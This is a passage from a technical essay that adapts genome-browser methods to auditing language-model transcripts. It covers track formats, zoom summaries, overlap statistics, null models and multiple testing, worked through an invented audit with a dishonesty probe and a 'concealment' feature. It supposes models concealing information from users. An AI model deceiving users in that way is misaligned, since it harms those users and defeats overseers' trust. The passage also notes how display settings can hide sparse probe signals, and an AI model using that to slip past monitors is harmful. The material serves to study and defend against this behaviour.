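The database searches only these five bins out of 4,681 and applies the start and end test to their contents. It has to search every level because a long gene that crosses the window may be in a larger bin. The larger bins hold few items, so searching them adds little work. However, a tiny item that spans the 64 Mb mark fits only in the largest bin, so every query on that chromosome has to read it. Kent and colleagues had noticed this flaw but not yet fixed it.

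A transcript of 100,000 tokens would fit inside one of UCSC's smallest bins, so a browser for transcripts would need much smaller bins, or none. Auditors will also have questions that can't be answered by looking up positions, such as where a certain feature is active in 10,000 transcripts. For these, the browser needs a second index that lists the transcripts and positions where each feature is active.

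### Letters, heatmaps and predicted tracks

Boxes and line graphs don't suit every kind of data. Transcription factors are proteins that bind to DNA and help switch genes on or off, and each binds most readily to a short pattern of letters called a motif. A box shows where a motif is, and a graph of scores shows which positions matter, but neither shows the letters.

Nair, Barrett and colleagues solved this with a display called dynseq, published in *The dynseq browser track shows context-specific features at nucleotide resolution* (2022). It draws each DNA letter at a height scaled by a score. Letters with negative scores appear upside down. When the reader zooms out too far to see single letters, the display changes to an ordinary graph.

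The scores in their examples came from neural networks that predict from the DNA sequence where a protein will bind. The attribution method DeepLIFT then estimated how much each letter contributed to the prediction. At a stretch of DNA that regulates haemoglobin genes, the rows for four proteins highlighted each protein's own motif. The row for a fifth protein, TAL1, strongly highlighted the motif of a different protein family, GATA. This suggests that GATA proteins help bring TAL1 to the site, which would be hard to infer from boxes.

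In another example, changing one letter from C to G turned a row of small letters into a tall, recognisable motif for the protein SPI1. The networks predicted stronger binding, which agreed with an earlier experimental study. This matters because attribution scores describe what a neural network relies on, which might differ from what a protein relies on in a cell.

The same display could show which words in a transcript contributed most to a probe's score at "passed". But a long word would look more important than a short one of the same height, so shading the background might work better. The scores would not need a new file format, because dynseq at UCSC reads the same files as an ordinary graph does, with one setting changed. Lee's (2022) announcement, *New bigWig logo/dynseq display*, credits the code to the Kundaje Lab at Stanford, so outsiders contributed a way of drawing data as well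 as the data.

A heatmap is useful when each position has many values. MaveDB is a database of experiments that systematically test many mutations of a gene. At each position in a protein, 19 other amino acids could replace the usual one, and each replacement may have a different effect. UCSC's new MaveDB track shows the results as a grid. For the gene CCR5, blue cells mark mutations that reduce the amount of protein and red cells mark those that increase it. A probe applied at all 60 layers of a model would produce data of the same shape, with tokens across the grid and layers down.

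Some tracks are computed only when a reader requests them. AlphaGenome, a model from Google DeepMind, takes a million bases of DNA and predicts the results of laboratory experiments on them. *AlphaGenome predictions*, a tutorial for another genome browser, JBrowse, applies the model to the gene TAL1 in two cell lines, one with the gene on and one with it off. JBrowse stacks the two predictions on one vertical axis, which it does only for tracks in the same units. The neighbouring gene STIL is active in both cell lines, which shows that the flat row where TAL1 is off is a real prediction and not a failed download. Auditors will need similar checks, since a probe row at zero may mean either that the model was honest or that a file is missing.

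The tutorial then tests a mutation from leukaemia patients that inserts 12 bases near TAL1. AlphaGenome makes one prediction with the insertion and one without, and JBrowse draws the difference. The two sequences have different lengths, so the software first maps the longer one back to the reference coordinates and merges the inserted bases into the base before them. An auditor who compares activations with and without an added phrase in a prompt would have to align the tokens in a similar way.

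A default setting can also hide a result in the difference row. The predicted gain at the insertion is a narrow peak in a mostly empty row, and JBrowse flattens it by clipping extreme values unless the reader turns clipping off. But JBrowse's *Quantitative track* warns that when a row is scaled to its full range, one anomalous value flattens everything else. Either setting could hide the signal from a dishonesty probe that fires on three tokens in a long transcript, so the scale should be visible beside the row.

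### What an activation track should hold

Genome browsers mostly use two kinds of indexed file, which *Bigtools* describes. BigBed files hold intervals with labels, and bigWig files hold one number per base and allow missing values. Activations need equivalents of both, and a third kind for SAE features:

- **Interval tracks**, for behavioural labels and human comments: start character, end character, label, and a layer if one applies.
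- **Value tracks**, for probes: one number per token at a stated layer.
- **Sparse tracks**, for SAEs: for each token, the numbers and strengths of the active features.

Feature labels, which could come from a public catalogue such as Neuronpedia, should be in a separate file with its own version number. Then somebody can correct a label without rewriting the tracks. UCSC did something similar in 2002 by putting details that weren't needed for drawing into separate tables.

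Every track also needs a record of its provenance. For the dishonesty probe, with invented entries, it might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Transcript | checksum of the text; characters counted from 0 |
| Model | name, checkpoint, tokenizer and number format |
| Location | output of layer 24 |
| Method | linear probe, version 3, with a link to its weights |
| Training data | 2,000 honest and 2,000 dishonest statements, with sources |
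| What the method read | activations only |
| Validation | error rates on transcripts not used in training |
| Threshold | 0.5; false alarms on 1% of honest tokens |
| Gaps | blank means not computed; 0 means computed and zero |
| Build | command, date and author |

An auditor can use the entry for the method's input to see whether two rows could agree only because both were based on the same text. For a feature label, the entry would name the language model that wrote the label and the passages the model was given.

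Raney and colleagues made the description page of a hub track optional, which saves contributors work but leaves some readers to guess what a track shows. *ENCODE data at the ENCODE portal* describes a better method, used by ENCODE, a large project to map functional parts of the genome. The project's portal generates hubs automatically and copies in details of each experiment, such as the biological sample and the target protein. Software that computes activations could fill in most of the fields above in the same way, and a browser could reject tracks that lack them.

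### How much space the data takes

Suppose that an auditor saves every activation for a long transcript of 100,000 tokens, from a model with 60 layers and 8,192 numbers per activation, at 2 bytes per number:

100,000 × 60 × 8,192 × 2 bytes ≈ 98 GB

If an SAE at one layer has 100 active features per token, and each takes 4 bytes for its number and 2 for its strength, the sparse track needs

100,000 × 100 × 6 bytes = 60 MB

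Most of this difference comes from storing one layer instead of 60. The raw activations of a single layer take about 1.6 GB, so the SAE features are 27 times smaller. Features for all 60 layers would take 3.6 GB and fit in the free storage that UCSC gives each user, but the raw activations would not. A probe needs only 200 kB per layer.

For a 500-token window, the features at one layer take up 300 kB, which a server can send almost instantly. The raw activations at all layers take up about 490 MB.

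The sparse file saves space but loses information, because an SAE reproduces activations only approximately. An auditor who still has the model can recompute the activations from the transcript. For everyone else, the file should include the size of the SAE's error at each token, which adds 200 kB per layer. Where the error is large, readers would know that the listed features are an incomplete account of that token.

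### Maximum and mean when zoomed out

When a reader zooms out, each pixel represents many positions. *Epiviz File Server* gives the example of 10,000 bases on a screen 800 pixels wide, or about 12 bases per pixel. BigWig files contain summaries at several resolutions, so the browser doesn't have to read every value. *GIVE*, a genome browser for personal websites, stores five numbers for each block of data: the count *n*, the sum *S*, the sum of squares *Q*, the maximum and the minimum. The mean is *S*/*n*, and the standard deviation is √(*Q*/*n* − (*S*/*n*)²). Small blocks are easy to merge into larger ones because the first three numbers can be added together.

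Browsers differ in which summary they draw. UCSC draws the maximum by default for graphs that users supply, although its help page, *bigWig Track Format*, recommends a display called "mean+whiskers". Another UCSC page, *Configuring graph-based tracks*, lists the mean as the default. The same data could therefore look quite different in two rows of one screen.

For a transcript of 100,000 tokens on 1,000 pixels, each pixel covers 100 tokens. Four possible sets of probe scores give these summaries:

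| Scores of the 100 tokens | Mean | Maximum | Tokens above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0 |
| One at 0.9, the rest at 0.1 | 0.108 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Ten at 0.9, the rest at 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.9 | 10 |
| All at 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.3 | 0 |

The mean hides a single high score, because the difference between 0.10 and 0.108 is too small to see on a graph. The maximum shows that score clearly but doesn't distinguish one high score from ten. It also exaggerates noise. If a probe gives false alarms on 1% of tokens, independently of each other, the chance of at least one among 100 tokens is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Most of the row would then look alarming even for an honest model, and more alarming than a passage where every score had risen to 0.3.

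Drawing the mean inside the range from minimum to maximum, as JBrowse's "whiskers" setting does, shows the average without hiding the extremes. For probes, it would help to store a sixth number, the count of tokens above the threshold in the provenance record. If a probe gives false alarms on 1% of tokens, an auditor should expect a count of 1 per 100 tokens in an honest passage, so a count of 10 is a good reason to zoom in.

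## Measuring how far two tracks overlap

When two rows line up in one window, a reader has found a coincidence at one place. To learn whether it holds elsewhere, somebody has to count. *The Human Genome Browser at UCSC* includes such a count for the human assembly of April 2001. It compares several tracks with the genes that biologists already knew, using three quantities:

- **Coverage** is the share of all positions that a track marks.
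- **Yield** is the share of a reference annotation that the track marks. Here the reference is the known protein-coding bases.
- **Enrichment** is yield divided by coverage.

Genscan, a program that predicts genes from the DNA sequence alone, covers 1.65% of the genome and 86.0% of the known coding bases. Its enrichment is 86.0 / 1.65 = 52.1. A track scattered at random would have an enrichment of about 1, because it would cover about the same share of the coding bases as of the whole genome. Exofish, a track of similarities with pufferfish DNA, covers 0.40% of the genome and 36.6% of the known coding bases, for an enrichment of 91.5. It misses most of the coding sequence, but a base it marks is more likely to be coding than one Genscan marks.

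Machine-learning researchers use two related measures. Precision is the share of a track's marks that fall inside the reference, and it equals enrichment multiplied by the coverage of the reference. Known coding bases made up 0.50% of the genome, so Genscan's precision was 52.1 × 0.50% = 26%. F1 combines precision with yield, which the same researchers call recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

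It is 1 for a perfect match and low if either part is low. The last two columns below follow from the 2002 figures.

| Track | Coverage | Yield | Enrichment | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genscan | 1.65% | 86.0% | 52.1 | 26% | 0.40 |
| Exofish | 0.40% | 36.6% | 91.5 | 46% | 0.41 |
| All human ESTs | 5.83% | 82.8% | 14.2 | 7% | 0.13 |
| Spliced ESTs | 1.11% | 72.3% | 65.1 | 33% | 0.45 |

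Genscan and Exofish have almost the same F1, but Genscan better suits someone who wants to miss as few genes as possible, and Exofish better suits someone who can check only a few candidates. In the EST rows, when UCSC filtered out ESTs whose alignment had no gap that looked like an intron, coverage fell by four fifths but yield fell by only about ten percentage points.

The UCSC group didn't report precision, because the list of known genes was incomplete and a "wrong" Genscan base might belong to a gene that nobody had found yet. They offered enrichment as a way of comparing tracks. It works only when the tracks are measured against the same reference, and a figure is hard to interpret without the maximum that the reference allows. On chromosome 22, which the Sanger Centre had carefully annotated itself, Genscan's enrichment was only 25.5, although its precision works out at 41%. Coding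 bases made up 1.60% of that chromosome, so even a perfect track could reach only 1 / 0.016 = 62.5, compared with 200 for the whole genome.

### A feature scored against a label

The same formulas work for activations. Suppose an audit produces 1,000,000 tokens of transcript, and annotators label 2,000 of them as concealment, meaning the model is hiding something from the user. An SAE feature is active on 5,000 tokens, and 600 of those carry the label.

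- Coverage: 5,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.5%
- Yield: 600 / 2,000 = 30%
- Enrichment: 30 / 0.5 = 60
- Precision: 600 / 5,000 = 12%
- F1: 2 × 0.12 × 0.30 / (0.12 + 0.30) ≈ 0.17

The enrichment is 60, but the label appears on only about one in eight of the tokens where the feature is active. Concealment is so rare in this set that even a strong association leaves most of those tokens unlabelled.

Precision also depends on how common the labelled tokens are in the transcripts. Suppose the auditors stage tasks that provoke concealment, and the labelled tokens rise from 2,000 to 20,000 in a million. If the feature still catches 30% of them and is active on the same share of the other tokens (0.44%), its precision rises from 12% to 58%, even though the feature is no better than before. Anyone who plans to run it on ordinary conversations therefore needs to know its precision on those.

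The 4,400 active tokens without a label may be false alarms or tokens the annotators missed. Biologists have seen both, and some apparent false alarms from a protein model turned out to be gaps in the database. Auditors should read a sample of these tokens before counting them as errors.

### Labels that cover whole passages

Annotators tend to mark whole sentences or paragraphs, while a feature may be active on a word or two. This difference lowers the feature's score on ordinary recall. Simon and Zou (2024) met this problem in *InterPLM* when they compared SAE features from ESM-2, a protein language model whose tokens are amino acids, with 433 kinds of annotation from Swiss-Prot, a curated protein database.

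One feature is active on two positions in the tyrosine recombinase domain of proteins. (A domain is a section of a protein with its own structure or function.) The feature's precision was perfect, but its recall was only 0.011 because each domain is hundreds of amino acids long and the feature marks just two. Its ordinary F1 is therefore about 0.02, which would make the feature look useless.

Simon and Zou kept precision as it was, counted per amino acid, but counted recall per domain:

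recall = domains with at least one correct mark / all domains

The feature marks every recombinase domain in the test set, so both its recall and its domain-adjusted F1 are 1.0.

In the invented audit, the 2,000 labelled tokens might form 40 passages of 50 tokens. If the 600 matching tokens are spread over 30 passages, recall per passage is 75% and the adjusted F1 is 0.21. If they completely fill 12 passages, recall per passage is 30%. A feature with the first pattern would alert an auditor to far more incidents, although token-level recall is 30% in both cases.

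The adjustment inflates recall for long labels, since a single chance activation counts as finding the whole passage. A feature active on a random 0.5% of tokens would hit 22% of 50-token passages and nearly every label that covered a 2,000-token transcript. Its precision would still be only 0.2%, so recall per passage should always be reported with precision.

All these scores also require a threshold above which a feature counts as active. Simon and Zou scaled every feature to run from 0 to 1, tried five thresholds from 0 to 0.8, and kept the one with the highest F1. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models* (2025) used a single threshold of 0.15 for HyenaDNA, a small model that reads DNA one base at a time. Its reference annotation came from the UCSC Table Browser and consisted of sites on chromosome 14 where regulatory proteins bind, converted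 into a label for each base. Genome browser tracks can thus serve directly as a reference for the features of a language model that reads DNA.

### Contrastive feature search

A researcher often starts with a concept and wants to know which of thousands of features respond to it. The developers of Evo 2 used a quick method called contrastive feature search. Evo 2, which *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) introduces, is a language model trained on 9 trillion bases of DNA, and one of its SAEs has 32,768 features. For each feature *j*, the basic search computes

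difference*ⱼ* = (mean strength inside the label) − (mean strength outside it)

and puts the features with the largest differences at the top of a list.

The subtraction lowers the scores of features that are strong everywhere. Suppose a feature for formal English has a mean strength of 6.0 in the concealment passages and 5.8 outside them, while a feature for secrets has means of 0.9 and 0.1. The differences are 0.2 and 0.8, so the feature for secrets ranks higher, although it would rank lower by mean strength in the passages alone.

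To find features for exons and introns, the developers changed the weights. They added up

*fᵢ* × (4*mᵢ* − 3)

over all bases *i*, where *fᵢ* is the feature's strength and *mᵢ* is 1 inside the annotation and 0 outside. A unit of strength inside the annotation earns 1 point, and a unit outside it costs 3. They ran this search on 50 exon-rich segments of chromosome 1, inspected the features that came up most often, and then calculated F1 on 1,000 human genes.

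A search for features that respond to harmful mutations included a useful control. Some mutations garble everything downstream in a gene or end its protein too early, while milder ones change a single amino acid or none. The developers took the features that ranked in the top 20 for both harmful types and discarded any that also ranked in the top 20 for a milder type, which left three. An auditor could search for features that respond to concealment in the same way, discarding those that respond equally to open refusals such as "I can't share that."

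*G4SAINT enables interpretable prediction of RNA G-quadruplex binding proteins* applies the contrast to whole regions of proteins, comparing RNA-binding domains with the sequence outside them. The SAE's training data excluded the test proteins, which removes one possible source of inflated results.

The search finds candidate features but doesn't measure how well each one overlaps the label. A feature with a strength of 50 on 1% of the labelled tokens has the same mean strength across those tokens as one with a strength of 0.5 on all of them, but only the second would give a useful row in a browser. Precision and recall distinguish these two features.

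### Chance overlap when marks come in runs

In the invented audit, chance alone would produce 5,000 × 2,000 / 1,000,000 = 10 matching tokens on average. If every mark fell independently of the others, the standard deviation would be about 3. An overlap of 25 or more tokens would then occur about once in 20,000 attempts, which is rare enough that most researchers would call it a discovery.

But marks are rarely independent of one another. Suppose that the labels form 40 passages of 50 tokens, and that the feature is active in 100 runs of 50 tokens. The expected overlap is still 10 tokens, but about two times in three no run touches any passage. Otherwise, at least one run overlaps a passage, and the overlap can be dozens of tokens long, which looks like a solid block of agreement on the screen. The standard deviation rises to about 18, and an overlap of 25 tokens or more now occurs by chance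 almost one time in five. An overlap of 600 would still be extraordinary.

A null model defines what "by chance" means by fixing some properties of the tracks and letting the rest vary at random. In *The Genomic HyperBrowser*, which describes a web-based system for testing relations between tracks, Sandve, Gundersen and colleagues (2010) show how much the choice of null model affects the result. An earlier study had reported that on mouse chromosome 17, H3K27me3, a chemical mark that helps keep genes switched off, occurs in regions rich in SINEs, a family of short repeated sequences. Sandve and colleagues divided the chromosome into 19 bins of 5 million bases and tested each bin for overlap between the two. The table gives the number of bins where the overlap was significant after correction for multiple tests.

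| Track randomized | Only total bases kept | Segment lengths kept | Segment and gap lengths kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| H3K27me3 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| SINEs | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| Both | 10 | 5 | 4 |

Every cell uses the same data. The null model in the first column scatters single bases, which no biological process does, and under it more than half the bins show an association. Under the stricter models, few or none do. Sandve and colleagues say it is difficult to choose among the stricter models and conclude that strong evidence for the overlap is lacking.

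The result also depends on the region tested. When H3K27me3 was randomized with both segment and gap lengths preserved, the test gave *p* = 0.0001 for the whole chromosome but was not significant in any single bin. This may be because the mark is much more common in some parts of the chromosome than in others. Two tracks can be common in the same broad regions without being related at any particular place. Similarly, in transcripts, a feature and a label might both become more frequent as conversations get longer.

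### Circular shifts

A simple way to keep the runs intact is to slide one whole row along the other. The auditor moves the feature's row by a random number of tokens, wraps whatever falls off the end around to the beginning, and counts the overlap again. After, say, 999 such shifts,

*p* = (1 + number of shifts with at least the observed overlap) / 1,000

Circular shifts keep every run and gap in order and change only the alignment between the two rows. They are close to the strictest null model in the table, which keeps the lengths of segments and gaps but shuffles their order.

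Shifting is valid only if any position could have carried any mark. This isn't true of most transcripts, which contain user messages and program output as well as the model's answers. If annotators label only the answers, a shift can move the feature's runs into program output, where they can't match any label. The overlap expected by chance is then too low, and the observed overlap looks more significant than it is. It is better to remove everything but the answers before shifting, and to shift within each transcript so that a transcript with many labels keeps them. Short transcripts allow few distinct shifts, so an auditor will need many of them.

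### Block resampling

Bickel, Boley and colleagues (2010), in *Subsampling Methods for Genomic Inference*, developed a more general solution while working on data from the pilot phase of ENCODE. Their test for two tracks works roughly as follows:

1. Pick two blocks of *L* positions at random places.
2. Compare the first track in one block with the second track in the other block, and vice versa. The rows come from different places, so any match is accidental.
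3. Subtract the match that the frequency of the marks in those blocks would lead one to expect.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and record the spread of the results.
5. Multiply the spread by √(2*L*/*n*), where *n* is the total length, because short blocks vary more than the whole sequence does.

For a million tokens and blocks of 5,000, the factor in the last step is √(10,000 / 1,000,000) = 0.1. Blocks have to be long enough to contain whole clusters of marks but much shorter than the full sequence. Bickel and colleagues suggest trying several block lengths and choosing one where the spread hardly changes from one length to the next.

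In tests on artificial sequences of 10,000 positions, where one type of mark came in clusters, block resampling estimated how much the overlap varies more reliably than two simpler methods. Resampling single positions and scattering the marks at random both underestimated that variation.

It also went wrong when the sequence consisted of two regions with different densities of marks, because the estimated spread was too wide and real associations could go unnoticed. Bickel and colleagues therefore first divide the sequence into fairly uniform regions, then draw part of each sample from every region. They need an algorithm to find the boundaries in a genome, but transcripts already have markers between speakers, which would make a reasonable first division.

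Using their own test, Bickel and colleagues reached a different conclusion from an earlier study. That study had reported that copy-number variants (stretches of DNA that some people have in more or fewer copies than others) tend to avoid coding regions. It calculated its *p*-values by placing the variants at random, although real variants cluster in certain parts of the genome.

### Overlap caused by a third track

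Two tracks may overlap because both follow a third, and even a well-chosen null model can't rule this out. Sandve and colleagues compared exon boundaries in yeast with the places where the two strands of DNA are likely to start separating when heated. Exons contain more G and C than the DNA around them, and GC content also affects how easily the strands separate. The relation was significant (*p* < 0.0005) when the researchers placed random exon boundaries uniformly, but it remained significant on only one chromosome when they placed them according to GC content.

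GC content causes similar problems with SAE features. In *Causal dictionary learning reveals and validates transcription-factor binding features*, Ali (2026) matched features of two DNA language models to the motifs of regulatory proteins. A simple comparison produced hundreds of spurious matches from GC content and repetitive sequence. Ali then compared binding sites with other DNA of similar composition and, as a control, scrambled the binding labels. The scrambled labels gave no detectable signal.

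To test whether a feature tracks concealment, an auditor would need to compare the passages labelled as concealment with unlabelled passages that are similar in speaker, length, topic and vocabulary. Otherwise a feature for the word "I" may score well only because concealment occurs in sentences about the model itself.

Simon and Zou also checked whether matches depend on anything the model has learned. They shuffled the numbers inside each of ESM-2's weight matrices, trained new SAEs on the shuffled model, and repeated the comparison. The real model had up to 2,548 features per layer that matched a Swiss-Prot concept with an F1 above 0.5, and the shuffled model had none. But the shuffled model still had hundreds of features that matched single amino acids, because shuffled weights still preserve the identity of the input token. An SAE on a shuffled language model could likewise have a feature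 for the word "tests". A high F1 is therefore no evidence that the model understands a concept if the concept's label depends only on which words are present.

### Six and a half million comparisons

Comparing an SAE's 32,768 features with 200 concepts gives 6,553,600 pairs. Even if no feature were related to any concept, a threshold of *p* = 0.001 would produce about 6,554 hits. Each would look like a discovery if a figure showed only its two tracks.

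The strictest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable risk of even one false hit by the number of tests. For a risk of 5%, each pair would need a *p*-value below 0.05 / 6,553,600, or about 0.000000008. Circular shifts can't easily produce a *p*-value that small, because it would take more than 100 million of them.

A more practical remedy is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false hits among all hits. Suppose 20,000 pairs pass the threshold of 0.001. Chance could account for about 6,554 of them, or a third of the list. Lowering the threshold to 0.0003 would reduce the chance hits to about 1,966, and if nearly all of the 20,000 still passed, about 10% of the list would be false. Sandve and colleagues used a limit of 10% for their bins. Whether 10% is acceptable depends on how much work it takes to follow up a false lead, which is little if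 an auditor only has to read a few passages.

Held-out data reduce the number of tests. An auditor can search one half of the transcripts for the best feature for each concept and test only those 200 pairs on the other half. At *p* = 0.001, chance would produce 0.2 hits on average. Simon and Zou split their data this way, using 25,000 proteins for the search and 25,000 for the test. They needed the split because five thresholds, 433 concepts and 10,240 features give about 22 million F1 scores per layer.

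Fitting a target to a feature involves comparisons that are easy to overlook because nobody writes them down. Evo 2's developers scored a feature for the starts of exons by counting the first 25 bases of each exon as correct, after seeing where the feature tends to be active. For the ends of exons, they counted only the last base. Both definitions describe the features sensibly, but the resulting F1 scores measure agreement with targets they had fitted to the features, so they will tend to be higher than scores for targets chosen in advance.

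The held-out data should also differ from the search data in the ways that later uses will. Evo 2's developers found a feature for prophages, which are viruses that have inserted themselves into bacterial DNA. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for detecting prophages, tested this feature on its own set of genomes. In some genomes the feature was active in the prophages and quiet elsewhere, but in others it was noisy or active in the wrong places. Its average score was 0.636 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, against 0.680 for a classifier trained on Evo 2's activations. That is a good result for a feature that nobody trained for the task, but a good average is little help to someone studying a genome in which the feature fails. Similarly, a concealment feature that auditors had tested only on coding tasks could fail on other tasks.

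Statistical significance does not measure the size of an effect. In another analysis, Sandve and colleagues found that 16 of 21 chemical marks near the starts of genes correlated significantly with gene activity, but for 6 of those 16 the correlation was below 0.1. With a million tokens, an enrichment of 1.2 can be highly significant and still useless to an auditor, so the enrichment and its significance should both appear beside the row.

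### SAE features scored against genome annotations

Two studies from 2026 apply these measures to many annotations at once. *Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference, compares Evo 2's SAE features with a varied set of human genome annotations. The features were more interpretable than the model's raw activations in 42 of 55 evaluations, and in 26 of those the F1 was above 0.7, which requires both precision and recall to exceed 0.53. Features from the middle layers did especially well, as did SAEs trained on several species and on longer stretches of DNA. The SAE had no advantage in the other 13 evaluations, so a browser that showed only SAE features would leave out some of the more interpretable rows.

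*Hidden State Genomics*, from May 2026, reports less encouraging results from SAEs for all 24 layers of another DNA model, Nucleotide Transformer v2. Correlations between features and reference tracks of regulatory DNA were inconsistent from layer to layer and were not enough to establish what the features do in the model. By contrast, *Decode-gLM* reports that SAEs on Nucleotide Transformer models captured more than 100 annotations across layers and model sizes.

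These results are compatible, because 24 layers give 24 chances to find a good match for an annotation, and a match in one layer doesn't imply a match in the next. Listing the scores for every layer, rather than only the best match for each annotation, would show this. The type of annotation probably matters as well. *Hidden State Genomics* concludes that the model represents local patterns in the sequence better than regulation that depends on many distant elements. Concealment may be more like that kind of regulation, since it depends on what the model has read, what the user has asked and what the answer leaves out.

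## Discovery from independent tracks that agree

Yield and precision compare a track with what biologists already know. To find a new gene, biologists look for a stretch of DNA that is blank in the known-genes track but marked in several others. *The Human Genome Browser at UCSC* describes the search for unidentified genes as a common use of the browser. Any one mark could have an explanation other than a new gene. A cell may copy some DNA into RNA by accident, and a stretch may resemble mouse DNA because it regulates a gene elsewhere. But if the tracks come from different kinds of measurement, one such explanation is unlikely to account for all the marks.

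### The gap beside ITGB3

Kent and colleagues' example lies on chromosome 17, next to ITGB3, a gene for part of a protein that helps cells attach to their surroundings. Many genes were already known in a window of one million bases. The EST, mouse and fish rows suggested more, particularly between ITGB3 and another known gene, NPEPPS. A closer view showed two candidate genes. One was C17001176, a small gene that the program Fgenesh++ had predicted and that resembled mouse and fish DNA. The other lay between C17001176 and ITGB3, where ESTs lined up with DNA similar to the mouse's.

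The ESTs came from human mRNA and the mouse row came from about 13 million random fragments of the mouse genome, so a laboratory error in one would not produce a match in the other. The mouse row alone would have been weak evidence, because it also had quite a few marks in two large gene deserts on chromosome 17, where the mRNA, EST and fish rows were sparse.

The US National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI) now lists a protein-coding gene with 26 exons in the gap, at chr17:47,323,955-47,441,312, in its record *EFCAB13 EF-hand calcium binding domain 13*, updated in March 2026. The gene starts about 10,000 bases after the end of ITGB3, by NCBI's coordinates for both genes, so its position fits the candidate supported by the ESTs and the mouse similarity. NCBI based the gene's reference sequences partly on longer copies of mRNA, which are better evidence than ESTs but of the same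 kind. The Human Protein Atlas' *EFCAB13* page adds a different kind of evidence, listing "evidence at protein level" for a protein of 973 amino acids.

What happened to C17001176 is less clear. The name does not appear in NCBI's record, which lists no other protein-coding gene between EFCAB13 and NPEPPS. The predicted gene may have been a piece of EFCAB13, because prediction programs sometimes split one gene into two. Or it may have been a pseudogene, a disabled copy of a gene that can still resemble working genes in other species. NCBI lists three pseudogenes in the area.

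NCBI also notes a potential readthrough between ITGB3 and EFCAB13, meaning that a cell may copy both genes into one long RNA. So in 2002, ESTs in the gap could in principle have belonged to an unusually long version of ITGB3. The rows showed where to look, but researchers needed longer sequences to determine what was there. Kent and colleagues chose this window as an illustration, so we can't infer from it how often such windows contain a gene.

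### Paired chromatin marks and long non-coding RNAs

Guttman, Amit and colleagues (2009), in *Chromatin signature reveals over a thousand highly conserved large non-coding RNAs*, made the search systematic. Their evidence came from chromatin, which is DNA wound around proteins called histones. Cells attach chemical marks to the histones. To map a mark using a method called ChIP-seq, researchers collect the DNA fragments that carry it, sequence them, and count how many come from each position. The counts form an ordinary graph track.

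Genes that a cell is actively copying into RNA carry a mark called H3K4me3 where copying starts and another, H3K36me3, along the whole copied stretch. Guttman and colleagues call this combination a K4–K36 domain. Their paper shows one region much as a genome browser would, with a row for each mark, so anyone who knows the pattern can recognise it. The pattern appears at two known protein-coding genes and also in the space between them, where no gene is annotated.

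The screen shows one example, but a program made the discovery. It slid a window along the genome, tested each position for an excess of the two marks, and kept domains at least 5,000 bases long. Guttman and colleagues then discarded every domain that overlapped a protein-coding gene or certain known small RNAs. In four types of mouse cell, 1,675 domains remained, or 1,250 under a more conservative definition.

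The data for both histone marks came from ChIP-seq, so the method could produce the same false peak in both rows. Guttman and colleagues therefore used other methods to check whether the domains produce RNA and whether that RNA codes for protein.

| Question | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the cell copy the region into RNA? | Microarrays covering 350 randomly chosen regions | Yes for about 70% |
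| Are the inferred exons real? | Amplifying each exon from RNA | 93 of 107 confirmed |
| Does one RNA contain neighbouring exons? | Amplifying across both exons | 52 of 67 confirmed |
| Is there a distinct RNA molecule? | Separating RNA by size (northern blot) | 15 of 17 regions |
| Does the RNA code for a protein? | Evolutionary pattern typical of coding DNA | Over 90% fall well below the level of known coding genes |

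The 70% is close to the rate for known protein-coding genes. The microarrays detected RNA from only about 72% of those, so many of the failures probably reflect the limits of the arrays.

Cells can make RNA that has no function. Earlier catalogues contained thousands of long RNAs from outside the known genes, but fewer than 5% showed clear conservation between species, and many biologists suspected that most were accidental. The exons in the new domains were clearly more conserved than other DNA between genes. Guttman and colleagues also predicted the new RNAs' functions from the protein-coding genes active in the same tissues. They tested one prediction by damaging the DNA of cells with and without p53, a protein that responds to such damage. Thirty-nine of the new RNAs increased only in the cells with p53, and about half of these belonged to the group the researchers had linked to p53 in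 advance.

The scan depended on the gene annotation available at the time. *Intronic RNAs constitute the major fraction of the non-coding RNA* (2012) moved 1,666 of the regions to a newer mouse assembly and found that 530 of them now overlapped the UCSC Genes track, including two within a single gene, Mecom. Some of the supposedly separate RNAs may therefore be parts of genes whose full extent nobody had recorded. Others may have been added to the track as non-coding genes, which UCSC Genes also includes.

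### How much a second track adds

Bayes' rule puts a number on the value of agreement. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. When a track marks a place, it multiplies the odds that a gene is there by

factor = (share of genes that the track marks) / (share of other places that it marks)

Suppose track A marks 80% of genes and 8% of places without one. A mark from A then multiplies the odds of a gene by a factor of 10. If the odds at a blank place start at 1 to 100, the mark raises them to 1 to 10. Track B has the same rates. If its errors are unrelated to A's, a mark from B multiplies the odds by 10 again, raising them to 1 to 1, a 50% chance of a gene.

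Now suppose that B merely copies A at a share *s* of places and works independently at the rest. Once A has marked a place, B's factor is

(*s* + (1 − *s*) × 0.8) / (*s* + (1 − *s*) × 0.08)

| Share of places where B copies A | B's factor | Combined factor | Chance of a gene |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 100 | 50% |
| 10% | 4.8 | 48 | 32% |
| 50% | 1.7 | 17 | 14% |
| 90% | 1.1 | 11 | 10% |
| 100% | 1 | 10 | 9% |

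A little copying causes most of the drop in the combined factor, which has already fallen by half at 10%. B marks 80% of genes and 8% of other places in every line of the table, so testing each track separately would not reveal the copying.

The calculation requires only that, once we know whether there is a gene at a place, knowing whether one track marks it doesn't help us predict whether the other will. The tracks can still be related in other ways. Two good gene tracks will agree at most genes because the genes are there, and both histone marks appear where a cell is copying DNA.

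The 2002 figures allow a rough calculation for real tracks. Spliced ESTs covered 72.3% of the known coding bases and about 0.75% of all other bases, so a match in that track multiplies the odds that a base is coding by about 96. The mouse track covered 82.3% and 3.2%, which gives a factor of about 26. Known coding bases made up 0.50% of the genome, so the odds for a random base start at 1 to 199. If the two tracks' errors are independent, a base marked by both has odds of about 12 to 1, or a 92% chance of being coding. The errors probably aren't entirely independent, because pseudogenes and the noncoding parts of an mRNA can produce both kinds of match. However, the list of known genes is incomplete, which makes both tracks look less accurate than they are.

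### Tracks that share their errors

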